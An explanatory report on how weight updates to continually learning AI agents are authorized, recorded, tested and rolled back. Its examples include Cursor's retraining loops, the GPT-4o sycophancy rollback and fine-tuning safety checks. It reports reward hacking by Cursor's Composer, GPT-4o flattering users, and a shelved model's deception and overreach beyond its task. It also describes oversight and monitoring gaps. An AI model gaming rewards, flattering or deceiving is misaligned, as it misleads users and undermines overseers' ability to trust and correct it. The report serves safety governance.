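# Authorization and provenance of weight updates in AI agents that keep learning

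## Weight updates, authorization and provenance explained

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to pursue goals with little human supervision. In most agents the model stays fixed while people use it. Some developers now retrain the model on the agent's own work and deploy the result, and anyone who runs an agent on a downloadable model can do the same. Each lasting change this makes to the model is a weight update. Authorization is permission for a particular update from someone entitled to give it. Provenance is the record of where the updated model came from. Both ideas are familiar from ordinary software but harder to apply to weight updates, because nobody can read a changed neural network the way a programmer reads changed code.

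### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls a weight. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it makes fewer. Developers of large models first pre-train them on enormous collections of text and other material, which takes weeks or months. They then refine the models in post-training, where the models learn, for example, to refuse harmful requests. Throughout this process, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. A checkpoint is stored as one or more files, and whoever holds it can copy, compare or restore it.

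Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. It can alter every weight, but a method called LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoRA writes the change to a layer as the product of two thin matrices. If the layer's weights form a matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter for it with r = 16 contains 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. The operator can store the adapter as a separate file and detach it later, unless someone has merged it into the base model and kept no copy of the original.

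A small file can still have large effects. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened two models' refusals, though less than training on harmful material did.

### Why an evaluation expires

Developers have mostly trained a model, frozen its weights, evaluated it and then deployed it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) examines how much depends on the freeze. A government institute that tests for dangerous capabilities receives a model M, tests it and writes a report about it. The report is useful because people then use the same M. Companies do change their models, but in separate steps, and they test again before each release. If a model learns while it serves people, they use M′ and then M″, and the report describes a model that is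 no longer in use. In a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan extended the point to alignment techniques, many of which also assume a single static model.

Barez's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers establish that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and over six months it becomes more skilled at exploiting them, which is an example of capability drift. Other users push back when it refuses, and many truthfully explain that they test security for a living. Training that rewards user satisfaction makes the model more likely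 to comply when users push back, so it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. The model may also become more cautious in conversations that resemble a test, in which case retesting would miss some of the change.

The story assumes that later training changes the same weights that produce refusals, and that nothing protects those weights. Researchers can test this assumption. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that gave almost no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, as many as 85.7 percent of the answers were unsafe. A comparison model trained on science questions lost only about 10 percent of its accuracy. The damage was mostly in the last layers, which turn an internal signal that a request is harmful into a refusal. The signal remained, and a few safety examples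 were enough to restore the refusals.

Other results are less uniform. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on two harmless datasets, and harmful compliance rose in all four combinations. The size of the rise depended partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, models whose training differed only in the seed fulfilled anywhere from 73 to 82 percent of unsafe requests. A year later, Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the same laboratory, at the National Research Council Canada, used training tasks with checkable answers and found that safety usually worsened early in training and then recovered. Two larger models ended about as safe as they had started, one smaller model ended up safer, and another ended up less safe. Some of the apparent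 harm was a measurement error, because an automated judge had marked meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe.

Training on harmless data makes the old test result a poor guide to the new model, even though it does not reliably erode refusals. These experiments support the premise of the CodeBot story, but they all used a single round of training on prepared data, so they don't show how fast a model would drift under live feedback.

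How widely the argument applies also depends on whether anyone freezes the new model before users get it. A company that retrains every day can still freeze and test each new checkpoint, and the result then holds until the next day's release, but this testing takes time and money. Barez worries that constant testing would become training material and teach the model to pass tests, but that happens only if the test conversations enter the training data. Testing is harder when the model learns separately for each user. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testing after every change would be ideal but is infeasible when learning is frequent and user-specific. They would instead let copies of the system learn in a sandbox, pause the learning at intervals to measure behavior, and use the results to forecast how deployed copies will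 change. They concede that the forecasts may fail, because tiny differences in early experience could grow into large differences in behavior.

### Four ways weights change in deployment

Most AI systems remain static after deployment (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026). When the weights do change, it matters who starts the change and who has a chance to stop it.

The oldest arrangement is to release new versions occasionally. The developer trains a new version over weeks or months, tests it and publishes it, usually under a new name. Evaluation results apply until the next version. Outsiders still have to take the developer's word that nothing changed between releases, and companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

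With frequent gated retraining, the developer collects data from use, trains a candidate model, tests it and replaces the current model if the candidate passes. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has done this as often as every few hours. At that pace a person can hardly study each candidate, so the person in charge tends to approve a procedure and its pass marks in advance, and software applies them.

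Fine-tuning services produce per-customer adapters, which the provider trains on the customer's examples and hosts. One base model may run with thousands of different adapters, and testing the base model alone covers none of those combinations. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such customer-initiated training from continual learning because someone deliberately starts each run. An account of authorization should still include it, because the customer chooses the data, the provider controls the training, and each can assume that the other has checked.

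Finally, an agent may update itself. An agent with access to its own weights, training code and a suitable processor can write training examples, start a training run and load the updated weights. Researchers have built agents that retrain their own model. Training on a model's own output may reduce its safety less than training on new material. Fraser and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on its own answers lost far less safety than one fine-tuned on human-written answers, but those answers were to general questions and the training did not involve a reward. Self-updating is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the original developer has little control over these updates. Developers cannot recall such models after release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that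 they become hard to trace once versions spread.

An operator can also change an agent's behavior without touching its weights, by editing the prompt (its standing instructions) or a memory file in which it keeps notes between sessions. If a note causes trouble, the operator can open the file, find the line and delete it. Barez likens the same repair inside the weights to brain surgery, since nobody has a reliable way to cut out one learned pattern. The practical remedy is rollback, the return to an earlier checkpoint, and it is much blunter:

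- After an occasional release, the developer can bring back the previous version and loses every improvement in the new one.
- Under frequent retraining, each checkpoint usually descends from the last. A fault that goes unnoticed for a week is present in all the week's later checkpoints, and rollback discards the good learning along with the bad.
- A per-customer adapter is the easiest to remove, but the customer loses everything that the adapter had learned.
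- With a self-updating agent, rollback works only if someone kept an earlier checkpoint where the agent could not overwrite it.

For this reason, some researchers want agents to learn in text wherever possible. The essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from Subramani and Arike's series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, favors memories that people can read, edit and delete, and treats the human ability to roll back an update as a key property of a safe design. It also accepts that weights will store some kinds of learning more efficiently than text. Text memories have another limit, because once a developer has trained the model on a memory file, deleting the file no longer removes what the model learned from it.

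### Authorization, provenance, integrity and attestation

NIST's *provenance*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term for computer systems as the "chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a system and its data. Provenance may also cover the people and processes behind the changes. InterPARES Trust's *provenance*, an entry in a glossary for archivists, reproduces the definition from the web standards body W3C, in which provenance concerns the "entities, activities, and people" that produced a thing and helps others judge its reliability. For a set of weights, the record should cover the parent checkpoint, the data, the training code, the checks and the approvals.

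Integrity is a narrower idea, meaning that a file is still exactly the one someone recorded earlier. Anyone can check this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and a well-designed function makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash gives no information about a model's behavior, and two checkpoints that act identically can have unrelated hashes.

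To sign a file, the signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. Standards for signing model files already exist. An attestation is a signed statement about something beyond the file's contents, for example that a certain program trained this checkpoint on that dataset, or that a certain machine is running it now. The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement's reliability depends on how the signer came to know it.

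An append-only public log keeps such statements in order. The log's operator regularly publishes a hash that depends on every entry so far, so if the operator rewrites an old entry, the log will no longer match the hashes that outsiders have saved. This exposes later tampering, but it does not catch an entry that was false from the start or an update that nobody entered.

An update can have some of these protections without the others. For example, an insurer runs a claims agent on an open-weight model, and only the head of claims may approve changes to the agent. On Monday night a scheduled job trains an adapter on the past week's claims, records the data, signs the file with a key stored on the server and loads it. This update has integrity and a good technical record, but it is unauthorized because the head of claims doesn't know about it. On Friday she looks at an engineer's test results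 for another adapter and approves it in writing. This update is authorized, but its provenance is incomplete because the engineer gathered training examples from several shared folders and kept no list. When the agent begins to reject valid claims a month later, nobody can find out which examples caused this.

A server with a signing key signs any file it receives, so a signature is evidence of approval only if the signer is the approver or has first checked for an approval. The approval should also include the file's hash. Otherwise someone could swap the file between approval and deployment.

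### The roles in an update

Seven roles recur in any update, whether people or programs fill them.

| Role | Task | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Requests the change and states its purpose | Scheduled job | Engineer |
| Data supplier | Provides the training examples | Claims department | Unknown |
| Trainer | Produces the candidate | Scheduled job | Engineer |
| Evaluator | Tests the candidate against the incumbent | Nobody | Engineer |
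| Approver | Decides whether it may go into service | Nobody | Head of claims |
| Signer | Vouches for the exact file | Server key | Server key |
| Deployer | Puts the file into service | Scheduled job | Engineer |

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a change may not also check and approve it. Friday's update met only half of this rule, because the head of claims made the decision but relied on tests the proposer had run. An agent that retrains itself could fill every role in the table, and it might also be able to edit the log. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* describes a US security control that addresses this last danger by having organizations assign responsibility for provenance records and protect them from unauthorized changes.

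Months after an update, a stranger with access to the record should be able to answer these questions:

- Which checkpoint did the trainer start from, and what is its hash?
- What was the update meant to change, and what was it meant to leave alone?
- Which examples went into training, who supplied them, and what did anyone filter out?
- Which code, settings and random seed produced the candidate?
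- Who tested it, with which tests and which judge, and how did the incumbent score on the same tests?
- Who approved it, what entitled them to do so, and does the approval name this exact file or only a procedure?
- Who signed it, who deployed it, and which users received it from what date?
- Which earlier checkpoint can the operator restore, and who may order the rollback?
- Who can alter this record, and how would anyone notice?

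## How live agents are retrained, released and rolled back

Cursor has published two accounts of how it retrains models on live use, which cover the training in detail but approval only briefly. OpenAI has published more about approval, including an account of a 2025 release that it approved despite its testers' doubts and rolled back within days.

### Cursor's loop

The simpler of Cursor's loops trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor records which suggestions users accept and trains the model on the results by reinforcement learning. This method gives each output a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

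Jackson and colleagues give an example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

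This kind of training requires constant releases. The algorithm improves a model using that model's own outputs, so after each update the existing logs come from the previous version. Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users to collect the next batch of data, and for Tab each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. An approver cannot wait for the finished model, because users must try each intermediate version before training can continue.

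Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle:

1. Software in the code editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
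3. Training adjusts all the model's weights, so the result is a complete new checkpoint and not a detachable adapter.
4. Cursor runs the candidate through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the candidate, which then supplies the data for the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours, and Cursor ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Users reach the checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

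Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and delay fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. The first two measures are close to the user responses that the loop rewards, so they are good evidence that training moved the model toward its target but weaker evidence that the code was better.

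### How training exploited the reward

A model trained with reinforcement learning can earn reward in ways its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor has described two cases in Composer.

Composer calls tools to do things such as read files. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, instead of risking a negative reward for a real attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how anyone noticed the problem.

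The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. Clarifying questions are sometimes useful, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back toward editing, and it made edits less often. Staff caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. The checkpoints involved had apparently passed the pre-release tests.

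Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't. This is plausible if those objections affect the reward. They did not in the case of the broken calls, because Cursor's own software had discarded the failed tasks.

### Up to 1,750 checkpoints a year

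At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor would ship at most about 1,750 a year (8,760 hours ÷ 5), but it does not publish the actual number. An approver who spent an hour on each of the 1,750 would need roughly a full working year. At Tab's pace, the maximum would be between 4,380 and 5,840 a year.

Jackson and colleagues don't say who, if anyone, approves Composer's checkpoints, what counts as a significant regression, how many candidates fail, or when Cursor would return to an earlier version. The test suite, CursorBench, is also Cursor's own, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Different employees may do the training and the testing, but the published account doesn't establish this.

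The pace also affects how far a fault can spread. With a checkpoint every five hours, a problem that staff notice after three days is about 14 checkpoints deep. At Tab's pace it would be 36 to 48 deep. Small losses can also add up. If a gate compares each candidate only with the incumbent and allows a drop of 0.2 points on a test, 14 releases could all pass and still lose a total of 2.8 points in three days. The operator can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint, although distinguishing such small drops from chance variation takes careful statistics.

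Frequent retraining makes it easier to reject a candidate, because Cursor loses about five hours of learning when it does so, whereas rejecting a major release can waste months of work.

### Similar loops elsewhere

Other products of 2026 mostly help companies build their own loops. In November, Microsoft added features for this to Foundry, its platform for building agents. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that a customer's experts can rate records of an agent's work, and that for some models the customer can run reinforcement learning on its own data while Foundry supplies the computing. Each improvement becomes the baseline for the next, so a customer that wants to catch slow decline would also need to keep an older baseline.

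RELAI sells a system that turns production logs into situations an agent can replay. The system then determines whether to repair the weights, the surrounding software or the agent's memory, and checks that the repair has not broken anything else. ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports that it produced a 10 percent improvement on a benchmark for RELAI's own support agent. Whether the system repairs weights or memory matters for authorization, because only changes to memory are easy to read and undo.

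Speakers at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a 2026 industry conference, were more cautious about this progress. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Denton presented learning from existing logs as practical now and continuous improvement of the model as a future prospect. Many business tasks have no agreed right answer to train on. In *Scaling up Continual Learning*, Malde (2026) described problems with deployment and training that becomes unstable on long sequences of tool calls.

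People who run their own models can build a training loop from published software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a rebuild of the Tab method on Continue, an open-source coding assistant. A suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab and as rejected if ten seconds pass without it, even if the programmer was interrupted. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of signals, including users' replies, tool outputs and changes on the screen. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) offers continual learning for deployed agents as a service. Cursor runs a test suite between training and release, but training a self-hosted agent doesn't require one, so the operator has to add it.

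### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account and covers the review of the update as well as the fault.

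OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each one, it tested many small changes separately, combined them and evaluated the combined model. The April candidate went through the usual checks:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off |
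| Safety tests that could block a release | Aimed mostly at malicious users, so they did not cover flattery |
| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |

No test before deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

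OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the new model partly by an A/B test of whether users liked it. Training and testing relied on the same kind of evidence, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed. This also limits Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacking, because people may rate flattering advice highly even though programmers notice when code fails to run.

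The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the model's system prompt, which quickly softened the behavior. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, in which time Cursor's loop could produce 24 checkpoints.

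OpenAI changed its approval process in response. It promised to explicitly approve the model's behavior for each launch and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release. Testers' impressions could now stop a launch even when A/B test results looked good. The company also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase with volunteers. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

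### Staged reviews and a refused release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model can enter the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a summary in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

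During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without internet access. Before employees use it for real work, OpenAI runs tests that include replaying past coding sessions to see how the new model behaves in them. During internal use, the model can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, and outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use.

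OpenAI has been more specific than Cursor about who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. Advice and approval are therefore separate, but everyone below the board works for the company that wants to release the model.

OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Its long-term aim is for this documentation to become safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence like those used in aviation. For an agent that never stops training, such a review would have to approve a period of learning in advance.

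OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that its reviews can stop a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would stay unreleased because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, pointed to the model's high levels of deception and its tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

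In 2025, OpenAI used its deception measurements mainly to track progress, but in 2026 a poor result on them helped to stop a flagship product. The case also shows the value of comparing a candidate model with the current one, because a model can be more capable overall and still be worse at reporting what it did.

### How a rollback works

A rollback depends on preparations the operator makes before anything goes wrong. The main one is a registry, a database that lists every checkpoint with its hash, parent, test results and storage location. It should also record the prompt and tool settings each checkpoint ran with. A separate entry names the version now in service, and the servers read this entry to determine which file to load. Releasing a new model and restoring an old one are therefore both done by changing that entry.

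A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, so saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year would take about 1.75 petabytes. To save space, the operator could keep every checkpoint for a week and only one a day after that, but rollbacks of more than a week would then be less precise.

Careful operators release a candidate in stages. They might send it 1 percent of requests, then 10 percent, while the current model handles the rest. A rollback during these stages takes little time, because some servers still hold the old weights and the operator only has to redirect traffic. After a full release, every server has to reload the old weights, and the operator has to decide what happens to conversations in progress.

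Either software or a person can trigger a rollback. Software can restore the incumbent automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when more tool calls fail than usual. This catches only problems that somebody chose to measure, and in the GPT-4o case the users' ratings looked fine. Other problems need a person to decide, which can take much longer than the technical work. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that stopping the job still took 2.5 hours. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds once somebody gives the order. The right to order a rollback also needs protection, since an attacker might want to force an agent back to a version with a known weakness.

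The operator then has to choose which checkpoint to restore. If the fault appeared at one update and stayed, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half contains the first bad version. Repeating this finds it among 14 versions in at most four tests. The method works less well for a gradual fault such as Composer's declining rate of editing, because no single update caused the decline and the operator has to decide how much is too much.

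In both of its cases of reward hacking, Cursor describes changing the reward and continuing to train, which engineers call fixing forward. It does not mention a rollback in either case. Fixing forward preserves what the model has learned since the fault began, but users keep using a faulty model until later updates correct it. OpenAI's prompt change on Sunday night suggests a middle course of immediately reducing the harm with a change that is easy to undo, then replacing the weights.

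### What restoring old weights does not undo

A rollback can return the weights exactly to their earlier state. The faulty version may still have left traces elsewhere:

- The cause may remain. If the reward or the data that produced the fault is unchanged, a loop that restarts from the old checkpoint can learn the same behavior again within a few cycles.
- Training algorithms keep an optimizer state, which includes running averages of recent adjustments. In Adam, a widely used algorithm, one of these averages typically keeps 90 percent of its value at each step. If the operator restores the weights but not this average, training starts off partly in the discarded direction. About 35 percent of the old influence remains after 10 steps and half a percent after 50. Another average, which controls the size of the steps, usually keeps 99.9 percent each time and needs nearly 700 steps to lose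 half of its old content. The remedy is to save the optimizer state with every checkpoint.
- Logs from the faulty period may return as training data. Cursor's method reduces this risk because it needs fresh data from the current model. A developer who reuses older logs should label each conversation with the checkpoint that produced it, so that staff can exclude the bad period.
- An agent's memories survive. The restored model will read notes that the faulty one wrote about a user or a project. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.
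- Other models may have learned from the faulty one. A smaller model trained on its answers keeps what it picked up. An adapter trained on top of the faulty checkpoint may also work badly on the restored weights, because its training corrected for a different base.
- Actions stay in the world. A coding agent's edits may already be part of a product, and a payment or an email has gone out. Some people may have acted on the advice that GPT-4o gave them that weekend.

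Each of these needs to be recorded if anyone is to find it later. One log of which checkpoint served which user, and when, would cover several of them, because an operator could use it to trace affected memories, training data and actions.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode is fairly strong evidence because outsiders saw part of what it describes. Users complained publicly, and chief executive Sam Altman posted updates during the rollback. On April 29, free users had the old version back but paying users did not yet, according to a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI also admitted that it had overruled its own testers, and it had little reason to invent that. Willison (2025), an independent developer who had found OpenAI's first statement short on detail, compared the longer one to a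 good report on a service outage.

It is much harder to learn how often such incidents happen. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after a public backlash, and it confirmed that it had shelved Astra after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. The public may never learn of a bad checkpoint that a company withdraws after an hour. OpenAI's disclosure policy now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the company has promised to look for incidents itself, but its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about what to publish.

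Developers may not disclose even which base model an agent was built on. The post about Composer's five-hour loop does not name the model that Cursor started from, and users had no way to look it up. In May 2026, Cursor said that both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 were built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A statement quoted in a thread on the forum Hacker News had called an earlier failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to include it in future posts.

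Outside assessors with access to internal records could settle some of these questions. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with the research organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. An assessor with employee-level access could check a company's registry for updates that the company withdrew without telling anyone.

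## What fine-tuning services check

Companies that retrain their own agents publish little about who approves the result. They publish more about updates that customers request, because customers want to know why their model failed a check. A fine-tuning provider can refuse such an update at several points. Researchers have measured which kinds of harm these checks would miss.

### What is still on offer

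OpenAI documents the most detailed tests, but it is closing its service. Since May 7, 2026, it has refused training jobs from organizations that had never run one, and in July it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each, along with all customers' fine-tuned versions of them. A provider can therefore set a date on which a customer loses both its current model and every earlier version it could have rolled back to.

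Microsoft offers many of the same OpenAI models through Foundry. In May 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also listed GPT-5, in private preview, and open-weight models such as Llama 3.3. Microsoft had already extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for current customers, with deployments running until March 31, 2027 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft's June schedule listed October 14, 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 family.

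Google is still expanding its fine-tuning services. In late November 2026, Google Cloud customers could train models on examples, on preferences or by reinforcement learning, and could continue training a model they had already tuned. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, runs Tinker, a service where customers write their own training loops and the company supplies the computing power. Many of the models on Tinker have open weights, including the company's own Inkling.

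### Accounts and training data

Microsoft's software enforces separation of duties for model changes. A Foundry User may train a model, but only an Owner may deploy it. An administrator can remove this separation by creating a role with both permissions. An Owner can also turn on automatic deployment, which puts an OpenAI model into service as soon as training succeeds, without requiring anyone at the customer to review the result.

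The data check comes next. In 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described software that scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the software finds such content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer receives a message naming the types of harm and is not charged.

OpenAI also rejects training files, but customers have complained that it explains less. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, one customer quoted an error message that gave two possible reasons: too many examples broke OpenAI's policies, or the file tried to produce outputs that would. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer wrote that OpenAI had never clearly explained what triggers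 the block. Such threads can't show how often the check is wrong, because customers whose files pass have no reason to post and outsiders can't inspect the rejected files.

The screen can also obstruct legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after its software flagged 70 violent items in training data for a classifier. Her organization needed those items and had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the training check has fixed thresholds. A model has to learn from violent messages to recognize them, and software that scores only the content cannot easily distinguish this from training a model to write them.

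The other two services give more responsibility to the customer. Google's overview of tuning describes no screening for harm. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* make customers responsible for their datasets, and allow the company to review their content but don't require it to.

### Testing the trained model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* briefly defines. They include threats, hate, instructions for self-harm, illicit advice, propaganda and the handling of sensitive data. If the model misses the pass threshold for any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which one. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and measures how often it produces the kinds of harm covered by the data check. If the model fails, Microsoft also names the failed categories and waives the training fee.

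Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds, so the party proposing an update doesn't set the standard the update must meet. If a customer pauses the training of an OpenAI model, Microsoft also runs its safety evaluations on the partly trained checkpoint before releasing it for deployment.

Microsoft records only the test's verdict, deployable or not deployable, so an investigator who returned to the case a year later could not tell whether the model had passed easily or barely. The test may also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. A useful record would therefore include the scores and the version of the test.

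Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes evaluation after training as an optional preview feature. The customer chooses the metric, and the sample code uses fluency. Tinker's terms describe evaluation as something customers do for their own information.

Even the stricter tests mostly check for forbidden content. Neither OpenAI's 13 categories nor Microsoft's list includes flattery, deception or exceeding an assigned task. These faults led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

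### Monitoring and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a procedure in which software sorts requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user without blocking the rest of the organization. OpenAI wrote this procedure for GPT-5 and later models, but the models in its supervised fine-tuning guide are all from the older GPT-4.1 family.

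Google also uses automated classifiers. If they detect something suspicious, Google Cloud may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, have employees assess them and eventually suspend the account. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Both companies' procedures are meant to detect people who misuse a model, so they might never detect a tuned model that serves honest users badly.

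Thinking Machines Lab treats the ability to revoke access as the main advantage of a hosted service. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places fine-tuning services between ordinary access and a full release of the weights. Customers can do more harm than with ordinary access, but the provider can monitor them, maintain guardrails and revoke access. On Tinker, the company has this control only while the weights stay on the service. Its *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export a checkpoint for use elsewhere, and the company can't delete an exported copy. After export, it relies on its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, which also covers modified versions of its own models and forbids removing safeguards to do prohibited things.

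| Step | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start | Existing customers | Users train, Owners deploy | Holders of a cloud project | Anyone who accepts the terms |
| Data screening | Yes | Yes, for listed harms | Not in the tuning overview | Optional for the company |
| Test before deployment | 13 categories | Simulated conversations | Optional for the customer | Left to the customer |
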